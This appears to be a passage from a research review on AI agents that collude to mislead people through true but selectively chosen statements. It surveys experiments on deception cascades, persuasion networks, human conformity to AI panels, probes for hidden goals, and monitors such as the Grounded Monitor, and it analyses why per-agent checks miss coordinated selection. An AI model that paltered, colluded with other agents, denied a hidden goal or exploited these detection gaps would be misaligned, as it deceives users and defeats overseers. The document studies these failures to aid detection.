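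The honest agents also had testimony from the other eyewitness, who always told the truth. The three agents that had not seen the final move referred to the two testimonies about equally often, but by the last round of discussion, 70.7% of their statements endorsed the deceiver's location and 25.4% endorsed the honest witness's. Some of this may have been reasonable, because in the most damaging version of the deception, the deceiver invented an additional move after the real last one. An agent could therefore believe the honest witness and still conclude that someone had moved the object again.

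Yan and colleagues also measured how many steps separated agents from the original testimony they relied on. An agent that cites the original testimony is one step away, and an agent that cites this second-hand account is two steps away. By the last round, agents that relied only on the true testimony were 1.33 steps away on average, compared with 2.66 for those that relied only on the false one. The false claim reached agents through other agents that honestly believed it.

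The false testimony continued to mislead the other agents after the deceiver had left. In a test with GPT-5.5, the deceiver testified and then left before the discussion began, and the remaining agents found the truth in 37 of the 120 stories. When the same agent left without testifying, they found it in 93. The single false statement therefore caused most of the harm, and the arguments the deceiver made when it stayed for the discussion added little.

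Observers with no evidence of their own were more cautious than the participants. When three observers read the finished discussions, they settled on the false location 18 times, compared with 51 times for the participants, and found the truth about as often (32 times, compared with 31). Observers who took part in the discussion made the groups less certain but no better informed. Those groups agreed on the false location far less often, but they also found the truth less often.

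Yan and colleagues used more recent models than Hu and colleagues, but set the models to reason only a little or not at all. Their study supports the idea that honest agents can carry an error further than the agent that introduced it could. It does not test collusion, because there was only one deceiver, or deception by true statements, because the deceiver lied. The groups recovered most often from the version closest to paltering, in which the deceiver passed on a true but outdated report and lied only about when it had received it.

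### Persuaders in larger networks

Two sets of simulations from 2026 examined how persuasion spreads through larger groups. Both measured opinions on political and social questions instead of beliefs about facts, and neither limited the persuaders to true statements.

*Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) reports 4,400 runs with four models in networks of 18 to 42 agents. One agent argued for a policy statement over ten rounds. In the four sparser networks, 69% to 83% of the other agents moved towards its position by at least a tenth of the scale, compared with only 22% to 52% in the densest network. When a second agent argued the opposite, opinions ended up close to what the model would have answered without discussion.

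The researchers could distinguish posts that an agent saw directly from a persuader from posts that another agent had relayed. In the runs with two opposing persuaders, direct posts from the persuader opposing the policy were associated with a total shift of 0.22 to 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1, and relayed posts with a shift of 0.015 to 0.053. Agents not assigned to persuade did seem to influence others, but much less than the paper's title implies. In the runs with one persuader, neither the number of direct posts nor the number of relayed posts reliably predicted which agents would change position. All of these figures are correlations. The agents' initial opinions also depended on their place in the network, so the effects of the two are hard to separate.

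Repeated measurements showed that many of the agents' opinions shifted. The agents announced a reversal in only 0.18% of their messages, so someone who read only the messages would have missed most of the change.

He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable*, asked how large a coordinated minority has to be. They simulated discussions among 200 "human-like" agents, which were language models with profiles based on real Reddit users, and added 80 AI agents that always argued for the same side. After 50 rounds, the share of the 200 that held the advocated position had changed as follows:

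| Topic | Without the 80 agents | With the 80 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Capitalism | 2.0% | 35.2% |
| Brexit | 8.0% | 29.5% |
| Abortion | 7.5% | 20.0% |
| Feminism | 0.0% | 0.5% |

He and colleagues give a range of 12.5 to 33.2 points for the effects, which omits the half-point effect on feminism. The same campaign can evidently succeed on one topic and fail on another.

On abortion, they also varied the size of the minority. Groups of 5 and 20 agents had no detectable effect, and the effect first appeared with 40. However, the number of readers who see the posts may matter more than the number of agents who write them. In another test, with a group of 50, a single AI agent whose posts reached everyone raised the share holding its position from 10.4% to 42.9%. When its posts reached half the group, the share was 23.4%. A platform that promotes one account's posts could therefore give it more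 influence than dozens of coordinated accounts have without promotion.

Some of the influence lasted after the agents left. When the 80 agents withdrew after 10 rounds, their position ended 1 point higher than it did without them. When they withdrew after 30 rounds, it ended 5.5 points higher. He and colleagues describe this as equivalent to the agents staying for all 50 rounds. However, the increase in the main experiment was 12.5 points for the same topic and number of agents, so the results seem to vary a good deal from run to run.

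The simulated Reddit users matched the opinion histories of real ones fairly well, but He and colleagues had no data on how the real users would have responded to 80 coordinated agents. A language model playing a person may be easier or harder to persuade than that person.

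## Experiments in which people were the readers

Researchers have compared how people respond to the same posts under one name and under several, which none of the tests on AI readers did. The comparison concerned opinions on social issues rather than beliefs about facts. In *Multi-Agents are Social Groups*, Song, Tan and colleagues (2025) had 94 adults discuss two questions in a group chat with AI agents: whether to allow self-driving cars on public roads, and whether violent video games make young people violent.

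Each participant talked to one, three or five agents, knowing that they were AI. The arguments came from a script and were the same in every condition, whether one agent made all of them or several took turns. The agents took the participant's side on one question and the opposite side on the other. Participants rated their opinions from 1 to 6 before and after talking to the agents.

Among people who disagreed with the agents, those who faced three agents moved 0.51 points towards the agents' position on average, while those who faced one agent moved 0.16 points away from it. The difference is about 0.73 standard deviations, which is fairly large, but each group had only about 30 people. Three agents also shifted opinions more than one did on video games, by 0.55 points, but not on self-driving cars. Five agents did not change opinions significantly more than one did on either question.

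### Pressure to agree

Participants' written answers suggest why the number of agents mattered:

| Participants who | One agent | Three agents | Five agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt pressure to agree | 3% | 12% | 20% |
| Reported some change of opinion when the agents disagreed with them | 18% | 29% | 37% |
| Found the arguments convincing when the agents disagreed with them | 32% | 27% | 36% |

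More agents made people feel more pressure without making the arguments seem more convincing. On a 7-point scale, pressure to agree about self-driving cars averaged 3.8 with five agents and 3.1 with one, but people did not rate larger groups of agents as more informative. One participant compared the five agents to "a high school clique that I wasn't a part of". Song and colleagues suggest that people see several AI agents as one system repeating itself, so they feel outnumbered without thinking they have heard more evidence.

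The researchers propose that five agents did no better than three because of reactance, the tendency to resist persuasion that seems to threaten one's freedom to choose. They also write that more participants rejected the arguments of five agents. However, they did not measure reactance, and the evidence for a backlash is thin. The five-agent group reported the most change of opinion and was at least as likely as the other groups to find the opposing arguments convincing. Its opinions became more extreme than those of the three-agent group only when the agents had agreed with the participant, so people were moving further in the agents' direction.

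The agents in the larger groups also praised one another's points, and the host of the chat sometimes remarked that they all agreed. Some of the pressure may have come from these remarks rather than from the number of agents, and someone who consulted five assistants separately would not see such remarks.

### Agreement on questions with a right answer

People may treat agreement differently when a question has a right answer. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, asked 260 people in Japan to make 50 predictions each. Depending on their group, participants predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to see a partner again. For each one, they gave a first answer, read advice from one, three or five AI advisers, and then gave a final answer. Every adviser was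 a simple statistical model that was right in exactly 70% of cases.

People were right about incomes 73.7% of the time with three advisers, compared with 70.6% with one. Three advisers also helped with the dating predictions but had no significant effect on predictions about reoffending. Five advisers were not significantly better than one on any task.

How far the advisers agreed mattered more than how many there were. When people with five advisers disagreed with the majority at first, they switched to its answer this often:

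| The five advisers' answers | Income | Reoffending | Dating |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five agreed | 88% | 67% | 65% |
| Four agreed | 74% | 38% | 42% |
| Three agreed | 30% | 21% | 28% |

A single dissenter made people switch much less often on two of the tasks, but the drop on the income task was too small to be statistically reliable. Dissent also helped people keep correct answers. In the three-adviser groups, people who started with the correct answer kept it only 21% to 42% of the time, depending on the task, when all three advisers agreed on a wrong one. When one of the three dissented, they kept it 60% to 75% of the time.

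Following a unanimous panel is often sensible. If three advisers are each right 70% of the time and err independently, all three are right in 34.3% of cases and all three are wrong in 2.7%, so a unanimous panel is right about 93% of the time. But if one controller directs all the advisers, it can make them agree at any time, and their agreement is then no evidence that they are right.

Some participants explicitly treated agreement as evidence. One wrote that "the majority seemed more correct, so I followed it". Tsuchiya and Baba present this as a counterexample to Song and colleagues' finding, and the difference between the tasks plausibly explains why the results differ. The question about the food additive also has a right answer, so the woman may well behave more like the participants in Japan. But the advisers were not trying to mislead anyone, and the researchers did not control when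 they agreed, so the cases on which all five agreed may also have differed in other ways from those on which they split.

### Unanimous opposition and gradual convergence

In *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction*, Lee and Lee (2026) assigned positions to three GPT-4o agents and had 127 people in Britain and the United States discuss a factual claim and a question of values with them. In one condition, all three agents opposed the participant throughout. In another, one agent opposed the participant and two supported them. The third condition began the same way, but the two supporters changed sides one after the other, until all three agents opposed the participant. Participants reported their opinion and their confidence in it after each of four rounds.

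On factual claims, unanimous opposition changed opinions more than gradual convergence did, by 0.68 to 1.06 standard deviations depending on the round. These figures measure absolute change, which counts moves away from the agents the same as moves towards them. For signed change, which separates the two directions, the effect of unanimous opposition was not statistically significant (p = 0.052). Unanimity clearly unsettled people's opinions, but the evidence that it moved them towards the agents' position is weaker. Of the 41 people who faced unanimous opposition on a factual claim, 10 moved towards the agents, 7 hardened their original view and 24 went back and forth.

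Gradual convergence affected confidence in the late rounds. By the last round, people who had watched the agents change sides were 0.77 standard deviations more confident than people who had faced a lone dissenter. Lee and Lee suggest that growing agreement can feel like accumulating evidence. But the study measured participants' confidence in their own opinions, which would also have risen among people who became surer that the agents were wrong.

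In *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow*, Sasaki and Inaba (2025) had 480 people in Japan discuss healthy eating with an AI persuader. Three of the four groups also met a second agent, which posed as another target of persuasion and at first raised doubts. In two of these groups it falsely announced in the third turn that it was convinced, and in the other it held out. Of the experiments, this is the clearest case of agents playing complementary roles in a plan that the person doesn't know about.

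The false convert worked best if it had chatted with the participant beforehand. People's stated attitudes to healthy eating then improved by 0.63 points more, on a 5-point scale, than when the second agent held out. Sasaki and Inaba also tested the persuader alone. Judging by their figures, adding the convert improved attitudes by only 0.27 points more, a difference that was not statistically significant. Without the friendly chat, the persuader and the convert together did slightly worse than the persuader alone. The holdout had a clearer effect, reducing the improvement by 0.36 points compared with the persuader alone. Colluding agents may therefore gain more from preventing dissent than from adding another voice in favour.

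### When people suspect orchestration

When agents repeated themselves, ignored what a participant had written or sounded scripted, Lee and Lee's participants often inferred that the agents were applying coordinated pressure, and held on to their original view more firmly. Some dismissed the agents that supported them as "yes-men" and gave more weight to the lone dissenter, because it seemed independent. In the condition with gradual convergence, participants also became suspicious of agents that changed sides without explaining why.

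These participants were right to be suspicious, since the researchers had decided in advance which side every agent would take. But they were reacting to the agents' manner, which is a poor guide to coordination. An operator could avoid suspicion by having its agents answer objections, vary their wording and give a reason when they change sides, while honest assistants could arouse it by happening to phrase things alike. Participants also wrote their explanations after the discussions, when they may have been justifying a view they had kept for other reasons.

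An operator could also exploit people's resistance. Lee and Lee warn that obviously extreme opponents could strengthen the belief they attack. A company that wanted the additive off the market could run a few clumsy assistants that insisted it was perfectly safe, in the hope that the woman would suspect the manufacturer.

Lee and Lee propose, but did not test, ways to give readers better clues than the agents' manner. An interface could show whether agents share tools, memory or search sources, mark evidence that several of them reuse, and record why an agent changed its position. It could also stop agents from changing position merely because other agents had, or ask the user to pause and give a reason when agreement forms quickly.

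Labels might help with shared sources, because people are less prone to correlation neglect when something draws their attention to the overlap. The woman could learn from a label, for example, that all five assistants used the same search engine. But if each assistant described a different alarming study, a label for reused evidence would not help, and each assistant could satisfy a rule requiring outside evidence by citing its own real study. The woman would need to know that one operator had chosen all five studies, which the operator has every reason to hide.

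### Groups in which AI agents outnumber people

In most of these experiments, one person faced a few agents. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead varied the share of AI agents in groups of 24. In each of 40 rounds, randomly paired members saw the same abstract shape, and each described it in one sentence. They then saw each other's sentence and a score for how similar the two were. People earned more money for higher scores, so each group had a reason to develop a common description.

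| AI agents in the group of 24 | Similarity of final descriptions | Who moved further towards the other side's wording |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | – |
| 3 | 0.75 | AI agents, but not significantly |
| 8 | 0.53 | People |
| 12 | 0.59 | People |
| 18 | 0.73 | People |

When there were three agents, they seemed to adapt to the people, but when there were eight or more, the people adapted to them. The groups with 3 and 18 agents agreed about equally well, but on different kinds of description. Common words included "rabbit" and "sit" in the group with 3 agents, and "triangle" and "square" in the group with 18.

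The agents had no plan and were not told to lead. Because they were copies of one model, their descriptions were alike from the start, and the agents changed them less than people changed theirs. The agents were coordinated through their common origin, without collusion. Chen and colleagues also told the agents in another group of 24 to keep to their own wording. That group agreed less well, but its agents had more influence on the ideas in the final descriptions.

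At the lower proportions of AI agents, people said they were less willing to adopt a description from a partner they took to be an AI. With 18 agents, this reluctance reversed, although people in that group agreed less with the final description than people in the group with three agents did. They may have adopted the agents' description for the pay, since 18 of each person's 23 possible partners were agents and matching them earned more than keeping a different description.

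Chen and colleagues relate their results to the malicious swarms that Schroeder and colleagues describe. The connection is loose, because using another player's words for a shape differs from believing a claim, and the agents were not trying to mislead anyone. Judging by the number of participants, the study also tested each proportion with only one group. The group with 18 agents had only six people, so the reversal in their willingness to adopt AI descriptions could easily be peculiar to that group.

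### What one agent can do

A single AI agent may be enough to mislead people. In *Learning to Lie* (Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues, 2026), teams of three people and one AI assistant answered trivia questions together. The people did not know the assistant was working against them. It learned to predict how their trust in their teammates would change and used these predictions to steer the team's decisions. The assistant harmed the team's performance whether its predictions were based on psychological theory or on data.

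Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, gave 165 people moral dilemmas. Some heard unusual answers from six people working for the researchers, and others heard them from a single simulated AI. When the AI gave reasons for its answers, it influenced participants about as much as the six people did. An experiment on collusion therefore needs a single-agent condition. Without one, the researchers could credit the group with an effect that one agent would have had by itself.

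### The missing experiment

None of these studies tested several agents coordinating to promote a false conclusion using only true statements. Costello and colleagues came closest to testing persuasion with only true statements, but they used a single model, which argued for conspiracy theories. Song and colleagues came closest on the number of sources, but their agents argued about opinions.

An experiment that combined all three could use questions like the one about the additive, for which researchers know the complete set of studies and most people have no firm opinion. Participants would give the probability of the target claim from 0 to 100, read five accurate reports and give it again. The core of the experiment would be four conditions:

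| | One assistant gives all five reports | Five assistants give one report each |
|---|---|---|
| **Five alarming studies, chosen on purpose** | Paltering by a single source | The full scenario |
| **Five studies drawn at random** | An honest single source | Honest, independent sources |

Comparing the two conditions in the top row would show whether dividing a misleading selection among several sources makes it more persuasive. The reports would have to be identical in wording, length and order, and the assistants could not refer to one another. The bottom row would show how people treat several sources that deserve their trust, and so what they would lose by distrusting them all.

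These four conditions would not isolate the effect of coordination, because five agents could all look for alarming studies without any common plan. A further condition would therefore give five agents the same goal but have each choose its study alone. If each picked one of the eight alarming studies at random, all five would pick different ones only about 21% of the time:

$$\frac{8 \times 7 \times 6 \times 5 \times 4}{8^5} \approx 0.205$$

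Agents with a common plan could always avoid repeating a study. The difference between readers' beliefs with and without the plan would measure its effect.

There would also be four comparison groups. One would read nothing, to show how much people's answers change when they are simply asked twice. Another would read about all twenty studies, and a third would read reports from five assistants that were allowed to lie. The last would read the same five reports as in the full scenario, with a label saying that one operator ran all five assistants, to test the kind of cue that Lee and Lee propose.

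The target claim should be true for some of the questions, so that the researchers can tell people who were misled from people who believe whatever they read. People who don't know how the studies were chosen should check every report for accuracy. Afterwards, participants should say whether they noticed the sources' names and whether they thought the sources were independent. The main result should be signed change, since Lee and Lee's experiment showed how much information absolute change can leave out.

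The experiment would have to be much larger than Song and colleagues'. Suppose that changes in belief have a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 25 points, and that the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a difference $\delta$ of 5 points between two groups at the usual 5% significance level. The number of people needed in each group is roughly

$$n \approx \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2} = \frac{15.7 \times 25^2}{5^2} \approx 392$$

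or nearly 1,600 for the four core conditions. With 30 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 18 points.

A later version could let participants ask questions, as the woman could in ordinary use. The colluding assistants would be allowed to decline to answer, but not to say anything false. The researchers could see how many participants ask about the total number of studies, and what they conclude when five assistants in a row avoid the question.

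## Why checking each statement and each agent is not enough

Readers may not notice a coordinated selection, but developers and researchers could look for it on their behalf. To catch a single deceptive AI system, they can check its claims against the facts, compare its statements with one another, examine its reasoning or internal states, and test it before release. These methods can reveal a fault in one statement or one system. In the additive case they may find none, because every statement is true and each assistant, taken alone, may have done nothing unusual.

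### Checking the facts

Fact-checking works well against an assistant that invents a study. *SoK* (2026), a survey of fact-checking methods that use formal logic, describes VeriFin, a system that compares financial claims with official filings. VeriFin accepted none of 600 incorrect claims, while other methods accepted between 6 and 92. But *SoK* also identifies a real limit of such methods, which is that a logically sound claim can still mislead because readers infer more than the premises support.

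Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, measured how badly claim-by-claim checking can fail. They took 1,303 accurate summaries of books and television episodes and had a language model split each one into events and retell them in a different order. In one story, Mike is violent before he and Amy break up and she goes out with John. In the rearranged version, Amy goes out with John first, and this seems to provoke Mike's violence.

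The researchers scored each checking method by its AUC, which is the probability that the method rates a randomly chosen accurate text above a randomly chosen misleading one. A perfect method scores 100%, and guessing scores 50%. FactScore, which splits a text into single claims and checks each against the source, scored 50.5%. The language model behind it, GPT-4o-mini, did only a little better when it judged the whole text at once, scoring 64.2%. Newer models would probably do better. However, these checkers were given the complete source, whereas someone who checks one assistant's answer against the study it describes never sees the other nineteen.

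Some fact-checking methods look for omissions. *Latent Causal Void* (2026) compares an article with related material and states the fact that seems to be missing. This could expose an assistant that described five alarming studies and none of the reassuring ones. It helps less when each assistant describes one study, because every answer then leaves out nineteen, whether the assistant is honest or colluding. Omissions are also hard for language models to judge. *RCMN* (2026) tested models on misleading public posts. The models could often work out what readers would conclude from a post, but they were much less reliable at identifying how the post misled readers when that depended on missing information.

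### Comparing a system's statements with one another

Investigators look for contradictions because liars have to keep their stories consistent. This doesn't expose agents who mislead someone with only true statements, since true statements can't contradict one another. An investigator could compare everything the five assistants told the woman and find no inconsistency.

Comparing a model's answers with and without pressure is more promising. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) used this comparison in *Telling FIBS* to create examples of lying. They kept only multiple-choice questions that a model answered the same way ten times out of ten, then added a hint that pointed to a different answer. When the model switched, they could be fairly confident that it didn't believe its new answer. The same method would show little in the additive case. Without an operator's instructions, an assistant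 might accurately describe a study that found no harm, and with them it might accurately describe one that found harm.

Asking the same question repeatedly can reveal selection by a single assistant. If an assistant picks one of the twenty studies at random in each new conversation, it will describe an alarming one five times in a row only about 1% of the time. But an honest assistant that always takes the top search result will describe the same study every time, as will one whose controller assigned it that study.

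Even when a model does contradict its earlier answer, it may be honest both times, because a prompt can sometimes change what the model appears to believe, as Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) show in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*. For example, an assistant whose instructions contain only alarming studies could sincerely conclude that the additive is harmful.

### Examining reasoning and internal states

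Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a monitor can search this text for signs of a plan. A lone deceiver may write that it intends to hide the twelve reassuring studies. But an assistant whose operator has told it to describe one particular study might write only that it will describe that study, as would an honest assistant with the same instruction.

Other detectors examine the model's internal states. A probe is a small classifier that estimates whether an answer is deceptive from the numbers the model computes while producing it. *Caught in the Act* (Boxo, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) reported that probes separated deceptive from honest arguments with more than 90% accuracy in the best case, but did no better than chance on the smallest models.

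Hollinsworth and colleagues trained probes on 152,980 transcripts, about half of which contained a statement that contradicted what the model had good reason to believe. In one test, two models denied having the same hidden goal, but one of them did have it. Nobody could have identified the lie from the text alone, but the probe distinguished the two models with an AUC of 99.5%. Results on other hidden goals were less consistent. Across eight models with such goals, the AUC was between 90.4% and 99.7% for five and only 63% for the worst.

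These probes detect statements that a model believes to be false. Hollinsworth and colleagues say they do not aim to detect misleading but true statements, or the intention to deceive. An assistant that accurately describes an alarming study believes what it says, so a perfect probe of this kind should not flag it. The probe should also not flag an agent that has sincerely accepted a false conclusion from others and passes it on.

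A follow-up question can sometimes turn a misleading omission into a lie. The researchers applied their probes to the model's answers to questions such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" If an assistant had left out the twelve reassuring studies to alarm the woman, an investigator could ask whether it was trying to alarm her. The assistant would then have to admit it, decline to answer, or lie, and a probe might catch the lie. This should work against a single assistant that chose all five studies. But if a controller chose them and gave one to each assistant, each assistant could truthfully answer no.

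Probes that target omissions directly are at an earlier stage. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, trained probes on fabrications, omissions or exaggerations and tested them on four other sets of lies. No type of training example worked best on all four sets, and a mixture of all three types didn't work best on any. On one set, where models denied having dangerous knowledge, most probes trained on fabrications had an AUC below 20%, so they usually rated honest answers as more deceptive than the lies. Hollinsworth and colleagues seem to have overcome part of this problem with a much larger training set. But the lies in all four test sets were false answers, so the results do not show how well a probe would recognise a misleading omission.

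A detector of deceptive intent would be more useful here, but researchers can't easily tell whether one works. Smith and colleagues argue that validating one requires examples confidently labelled as strategic deception, and that such labels depend on uncertain claims about a model's beliefs and goals. They discuss two copies of a model that Farquhar and others trained to assess loan applications. The first copy summarised each application and the second decided on it. The training rewarded decisions that favoured certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. The first copy learned to describe applicants from the disfavoured countries more critically, and the second decided accordingly. It is unclear whether a deception detector should flag this, because the first copy may have only acquired a habit of criticising certain applicants, without planning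 to fool anyone. An assistant that had learned to prefer alarming studies because they hold users' attention would be equally unclear.

### Testing each assistant before release

A developer can test an assistant on many questions and look for a pattern. Suppose the developer asks about twenty additives, each with the same mix of studies. An honest assistant that picks one study at random for each additive will describe about eight alarming studies, and one that always picks an alarming study will describe twenty. Testing an assistant on its own can therefore expose a general bias, provided it behaves the same way after the test. Smith and colleagues warn that a capable system might recognise the test and behave well until its release.

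A harmful tendency can also depend on the situation. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model to recommend a fictional cloud provider, Bird Labs, to business customers and to deny having this goal. The model behaved normally with users on the free plan, so a tester who used only free accounts would have missed the tendency. When business customers asked about the goal, the probe caught 94% of the false denials and wrongly flagged 2% of honest ones. When free users asked, the model gave the same denial, but the probe flagged it only 2% of the time. The researchers suggest that the model, in the role it plays for free users, may "believe" it has no such goal.

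Collusion adds situations that a test of one assistant cannot include. A controller may give its instructions months after release and mention only one additive. In other cases, the presence of other agents is the trigger. In De Marzo and colleagues' experiments, groups could get stuck on an answer that their model would not tend to give on its own, and no test of a single agent would have shown this.

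### What five answers reveal about collusion

An observer who sees the assistants' answers together has evidence that none of these checks provides. Suppose the observer knows that eight of the twenty studies found harm. A colluding assistant always describes one of those eight, while an honest assistant that picks a study at random does so 40% of the time. One answer describing harm therefore has a likelihood ratio of 2.5 to 1 in favour of collusion.

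This is too weak to act on. If 10 in every 1,000 assistants the observer checks are colluding, flagging every assistant that gives an alarming answer will catch all 10, but it will also flag about 396 honest ones.

Five alarming answers from independent assistants are much stronger evidence:

$$\frac{P(\text{five alarming answers} \mid \text{collusion})}{P(\text{five alarming answers} \mid \text{honest, independent})} = \frac{1}{0.4^5} \approx 98$$

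If the observer initially put the probability that the group was colluding at 1%, that estimate should now be about 50%. This is enough to justify investigating the group, but not to conclude that it colluded.

The observer needs to see all five conversations and know what the studies in the pool found. If sixteen of the twenty studies had found harm, five honest assistants would often all describe alarming ones, and the ratio would be only about 3 to 1.

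The calculation also assumes that honest assistants choose independently. If all five honestly take the top result from the same search ranking, they will all describe the same study, and that study will be alarming 40% of the time. The five answers then count as one, and the ratio falls back to 2.5 to 1. An observer who is unsure whether the assistants share a ranking gets a result in between:

| Chance that honest assistants share one ranking | Likelihood ratio for collusion | Probability of collusion, starting from 1% |
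|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98 | 50% |
| 10% | 20 | 17% |
| 50% | 4.9 | 4.7% |
| 100% | 2.5 | 2.5% |

A 10% chance of a shared ranking removes most of the evidence that five matching answers would otherwise provide, because five answers are much more likely to match with a shared ranking than without one.

The observer can learn more by noting which studies the assistants describe. Five assistants that all take the top result will describe the same study, so five different alarming studies are evidence against that explanation. Honest assistants choosing independently would describe five different alarming studies only about once in 476 times. But honest assistants could also do so if they shared a page of results that listed only alarming studies, and colluders could avoid this suspicious pattern by all describing the same study.

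### How alike honest assistants are

Whether the true ratio is closer to 98 or to 2.5 depends on how similar honest assistants are, and some models are very similar. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Among the models that Kim and colleagues compared, one from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. The researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models, but an investigator who relied on matching answers would have accused them of coordinating.

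Automated checks can also miss mistakes when the model doing the checking resembles the one being checked. Kim and colleagues found that a model grading others overrated those less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake.

Similarity is harder to measure when questions have no single right answer, as when an assistant chooses which study to describe. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) collected answers from 25 models to 100 open-ended requests and converted each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Different models' answers to the same request had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for answers to unrelated requests.

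Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that unrelated requests are too easy a comparison. Answers to the same request have a similarity score of about 0.7 even when they express different ideas, because they share a topic and a format. Some extra similarity remained, as pairs of answers in the original data exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs that expressed different ideas. Neither study measured how similar people's answers would be.

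The critics' own data still include a case of strong agreement. They asked 15 models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for a metaphor about time, and 80.5% of the 750 answers compared it to a river. Five of these answers drawn at random would all mention a river about a third of the time. Of the twelve topics they tried, time drew some of the least varied answers, so this is close to a worst case. But it shows that an investigator needs to know how often honest models agree on a particular question before treating agreement on it as suspicious.

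AI search tools differ more than these results might suggest. *Scoring With the Engine* (2026) compared the pages that ChatGPT, Copilot, Google and Perplexity cited for a small set of questions. Of 528 different pages, 96.4% appeared in only one tool's answers, and none appeared in all four. In *Answer Bubbles* (2026), ChatGPT's search tool shared only about a quarter of its 100 most-cited websites with Google's results, while Google's AI summaries shared 68% with Google's ordinary search. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026) found that the tools had several leading websites in common, but that most also cited many sites that the others rarely or never used. Some tools favoured their owners' websites. Baidu's own sites made up 24.4% of the citations from its assistant Wenxin, nearly 14 times their share on other platforms.

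One shared ranking for all five assistants is therefore an extreme assumption. It is more plausible for an obscure additive than for a popular subject, because *Navigating the Shift* (2026) found that AI search tools rely on a concentrated set of shared sources for niche subjects. Assistants that cite different pages can also be relying on the same study. If five assistants cited five news articles about one alarming paper, a count of shared pages would show no overlap. None of these measurements counts shared studies, which the calculation requires, so the ratio for a real group of assistants could be anywhere between 2.5 and 98.

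### Who can see the whole pattern

If the woman's five assistants belong to five companies, each company sees only one conversation. Each has evidence of 2.5 to 1, which is no reason to suspect anything. The woman sees all five conversations but doesn't know there are twenty studies. A toxicologist may know all twenty studies but hasn't seen the conversations.

The companies could combine their evidence, but they would first have to confirm that the five conversations involved the same person. To do that, they would have to share who she is and what she asked. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation requires a legal basis for such sharing and sets stricter conditions for health data. Those conditions could matter here because a question about a food additive may reveal something about her health. The companies may also be reluctant to show competitors how their assistants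 perform.

Companies could avoid most of the privacy problem by sharing only totals, such as how often each company's assistant described an alarming study when someone asked about the additive. If the expected share is 40% and all five companies report nearly 100%, something is steering the answers. This would expose a campaign aimed at everyone, but could easily miss one aimed at a few people. Suppose each company has 1,000 conversations about the additive and the controller influences ten of them. The expected number of alarming answers rises from 400 to 406, while chance alone typically moves it by about 15 in either direction.

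The operator of a social platform has a better view, because it can see and compare every account's posts. Most methods for examining whole groups depend on this kind of access.

### Whether more agents mean more leaks

A natural objection is that conspiracies become harder to keep secret as they grow. If each of $n$ agents independently has a probability $q$ of exposing the plan, the probability that at least one does so is

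$$1-(1-q)^n$$

With $q$ at 5%, the chance that at least one agent talks is 5% for one agent, 23% for five and 92% for fifty. This resembles Drexler's argument that larger groups of AI systems find collusion harder. The reasoning is sound when the agents know the plan, can abandon it, and decide separately whether to do so. Five assistants from rival companies that had agreed to alarm the woman would run the risk of one of them talking. Someone also has to believe the agent that talks. Smith and colleagues point out that language models readily play roles, so an investigator might struggle to tell a real confession from an invented one.

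The formula doesn't apply when one controller directs all the assistants and tells each only which study to describe. Each assistant can reveal its own instruction, but describing a study accurately is an ordinary task, and the assistant doesn't know about the other four. Fifty copies of one model don't give fifty independent chances of a refusal, because the controller can try the instruction on one copy first and reword it if that copy refuses. More assistants leave more records, but these would incriminate the controller only if someone collected them and recognised what they had in common.

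When there is no explicit plan, no agent has a secret to reveal. The agents may have drifted into choosing alarming studies because such posts attract attention, or they may have found those studies on web pages that a company had planted. In either case, they could answer every question about their conduct truthfully. One of them might still mention the twelve reassuring studies by chance, which would help the woman but would not tell an investigator why the other agents had left them out.

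## Methods that examine the whole group, and their error rates

A platform operator or researcher who can see all the agents' output can look for patterns that don't appear in any single statement. Some methods examine the posts' combined content, others compare how the accounts behave, and a few audit the agents' actions or internal states. These methods can catch groups that checks on single agents miss, but they also raise false alarms about honest groups.

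### Checking whether any post establishes the claim

In their follow-up paper, Hu and colleagues propose the Grounded Monitor, which checks a feed before an AI reader judges it. A language model, GPT-4.1-mini, reads the posts one at a time and gives each one of four labels based on how it relates to a target claim. A post "grounds" the claim if the claim must be true whenever the post is accurate. An "abductive" post makes the claim plausible without establishing it. The remaining posts either undermine the claim or are irrelevant to it. If the claim is that an airport has closed, an official closure notice grounds it, while a report of long delays is only abductive.

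The monitor then calculates how strongly the feed promotes the claim, which Hu and colleagues call its salience:

$$\text{salience} = \frac{\text{grounding posts} + \text{abductive posts} - \text{undermining posts}}{\text{half of all posts, rounded up}}$$

Results below 0 count as 0, and results above 1 count as 1. The monitor raises an alarm when salience is at least 0.5 and no post grounds the claim. The reader still sees the whole feed, with a warning that nothing in it establishes the claim.

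This rule works well on the woman's five alarming reports. No single study proves that the additive is harmful, so all five reports are abductive. The salience is therefore 1, and the monitor raises an alarm. If the feed described all twenty studies, eight would support the claim and twelve would undermine it, so the salience would be 0 and the monitor would not raise an alarm.

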